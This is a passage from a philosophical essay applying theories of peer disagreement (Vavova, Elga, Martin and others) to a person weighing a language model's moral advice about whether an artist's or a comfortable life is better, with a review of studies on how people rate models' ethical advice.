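Vavova defends a position between these extremes, using an example with a different Ann and Beth. Suppose you disagree with three people about abortion. Ann agrees with you on every other moral question, Beth disagrees with you on many of them, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees on all of them. Ann's disagreement should trouble you most, because you have plenty of common ground on which to recognise her as a good judge, and you have none with Clarisse.

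Elga would also let you disregard Clarisse, but Vavova's reason is different. Vavova's version of conciliation requires you to become less confident only if you have a good independent reason to think the other person is at least as likely to be right. You have no independent reasons to go on with Clarisse, so conciliation doesn't apply, and you can't count her as an inferior either.

A stricter rule would make you revise your view unless you had a good independent reason to think yourself the better judge. Vavova rejects it because of cases like Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything. Zelda disputes any reason you could offer, so the rule would make you give up all your beliefs.

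The model is probably much closer to this Ann than to Clarisse. It learned from human writing, so it will usually agree with Leo that cruelty is wrong and that friendship and music make life better. He therefore can't dismiss it for lack of common ground. Vavova also lists what makes a good life among the questions on which agnosticism may be reasonable, since the evidence is often murky and people have a lot at stake. If so, Leo was probably too confident at 80% even before he asked anyone.

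But Leo and the model may lack common ground where Leo needs it. Suppose the model cites surveys in which people with varied lives are more satisfied, and Leo replies that satisfaction doesn't measure how good a life is. They now disagree about what counts as evidence, and which of them is the poor judge depends on whether satisfaction is the right measure.

On Martin's view, an opponent who rejects the standard Leo judges by is not his peer, but that doesn't make the opponent his inferior. So the model's disagreement gives Leo no reason to become less confident, nor does its failure to meet his standard give him a reason to become more confident.

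Leo can still listen to an opponent he can't rate. *Cognitive Peerhood, Epistemic Disdain, and Affective Polarisation* (Lavorerio 2023) describes treating someone as a cognitive peer as an attitude of taking them seriously, which doesn't require measuring their abilities. Deep disagreements tend to destroy this attitude. When a preacher toured American campuses in the 1970s, students heckled him and called him crazy, he called them drunkards and sinners, and each side thought the other was incapable of rational argument. Leo would risk a similar mistake if he dismissed the model's answer because "it's only a machine" without explaining why that makes it a worse judge of this question.

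### How people rate models' moral advice

Because researchers can't check moral advice against agreed answers, many have asked people to rate it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral judgments by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's more highly, but the human judgments came from undergraduates.

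Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a harder test, comparing GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

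Ordinary readers might miss flaws that an ethicist would notice, so *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) included business students and a panel of academics and clergy. When participants chose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's without knowing the sources, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 34% to 75%.

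Meincke and colleagues then ran an experiment with 642 people, whom they divided into three groups:

| What people saw | Share who preferred the human adviser or advice |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

People were much less likely to prefer the human after reading the model's advice, though a small majority still did when they knew the sources. This suggests that people like the model's advice more than they expect to, but not that the advice is right, because readers can rate it only by their own moral judgment. Suppose 60 out of 100 readers already think comfortable lives are better, and each prefers the advice that matches their own view. Then 60 will prefer the model's answer to Leo whether or not it is correct. Asking experts doesn't solve this, since ethicists disagree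 about such questions too.

Ratings can also reflect how well someone writes. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the apparent moral superiority of models to their style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. But their participants judged which advice was more useful, and a reader may find advice useful because it sets out the options clearly. Skill at setting out options would help Leo think about his choice, but it doesn't show that a model can tell which of two lives is better.

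Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models' judgments with a standard, such as the views of experts or people recruited online. Snoswell and colleagues think that, except in extreme cases, nobody has a set of true moral answers to use as the standard. They would rather test whether a model's verdicts are reasonable, consistent and well justified. That seems a better test of a moral adviser, but it can't settle Leo's dispute with the model, because both answers are reasonable.

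### Whether an even-handed model has a view

A model might tell Leo that either life can be good and that the choice depends on what he values. Developers have a reason to train models to answer this way, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. Snoswell and colleagues also want models to be steerable, so that users can have them reason within different ethical frameworks.

A steerable model might defend the artist's life when told to value excellence above all, and the comfortable life when told to value happiness. Neither answer has to be its own view, just as an actor's lines don't have to express what the actor believes. But if, without such instructions, the model favours comfort however Leo words the question, and relies on that judgment when it gives him related advice, then on a functional account of belief it has a view he can disagree with.

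If the model answers that neither life is better than the other, it contradicts Leo even though its answer is balanced. It doesn't contradict him if it declines to answer. It could also give each life a 50% chance of being the better one. If Leo then counted it as a peer, averaging their probabilities would lower his confidence from 80% to 65%.

But training may have taught the model to give balanced answers to every controversial question. It would then answer 50% whether the arguments favoured art or comfort, so its answer shouldn't change his view. He can test this by asking it other controversial questions where he thinks one side has much better arguments. If the model takes sides on those, its balanced answer about art is more likely to reflect the arguments.

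### How far Leo should move

Leo's model didn't give a balanced answer. Suppose it favours the comfortable life every time he asks. The positions then have these implications for his 80% confidence that the artist's life is better:

| Position | How Leo should treat the model | His new confidence |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath's argument, if it extends to models | As a peer, like anyone else | 50% |
| Simpson | As a peer, unless he has neutral grounds for rating it lower | 50% without such grounds |
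| Elga, if Leo thinks it judges related questions as well as he does | As a peer | 50% |
| Elga, if Leo thinks it is right about only 40% of such questions | As worse than a coin toss | 86% |
| Vavova, given enough common ground | As a peer | About 50% |
| Martin, if they dispute the standards | As neither a peer nor an inferior | 80% |
| Steadfast view | As a peer he may still disagree with | Up to 80% |

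The 86% figure assumes that errors are independent. In defense of the steadfast view, which seems the most dogmatic after Elga's, *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement* argues that people can hold on to a moral view and still be intellectually humble. Leo could keep believing that the artist's life is better while doubting that he has weighed the evidence well.

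In practice, Leo won't be sure how to classify the model. Vavova thinks that how far he should move depends partly on how confident he is that it is his peer. Suppose that, after reading its answer, he is 40% confident that it is a peer and otherwise thinks its answer is worth no more than a coin toss. His confidence should then be 68%:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%

A moderate shift like this seems about right. The model's wide information and lack of a personal stake are reasons to take it seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of reliability than a record of correct answers. Leo may have to lower his confidence further because of his own stake in the question, which would be a reason for doubt even if the model had agreed with him.

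Someone deciding whether to sell his piano shouldn't simply adopt a language model's answer. If he sold it and could explain why only by saying that a model had told him comfort was better, his friends would find this very strange, though they wouldn't if he had asked it the way to the station. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a similar case, in which John slaps a colleague for misreading his question and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible. The paper argues that this is odd because deferring to someone about morality usually means deferring to a peer, and it is odd to replace your own judgment with that of someone no better placed to judge.

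Leo can learn more from the model's reasons than from its verdict. If one reason is that he has never tried a varied life, he can cut his practice to two hours a day for a summer and see what he misses. That would teach him something about both lives, but not what he would come to care about after twenty years of either.
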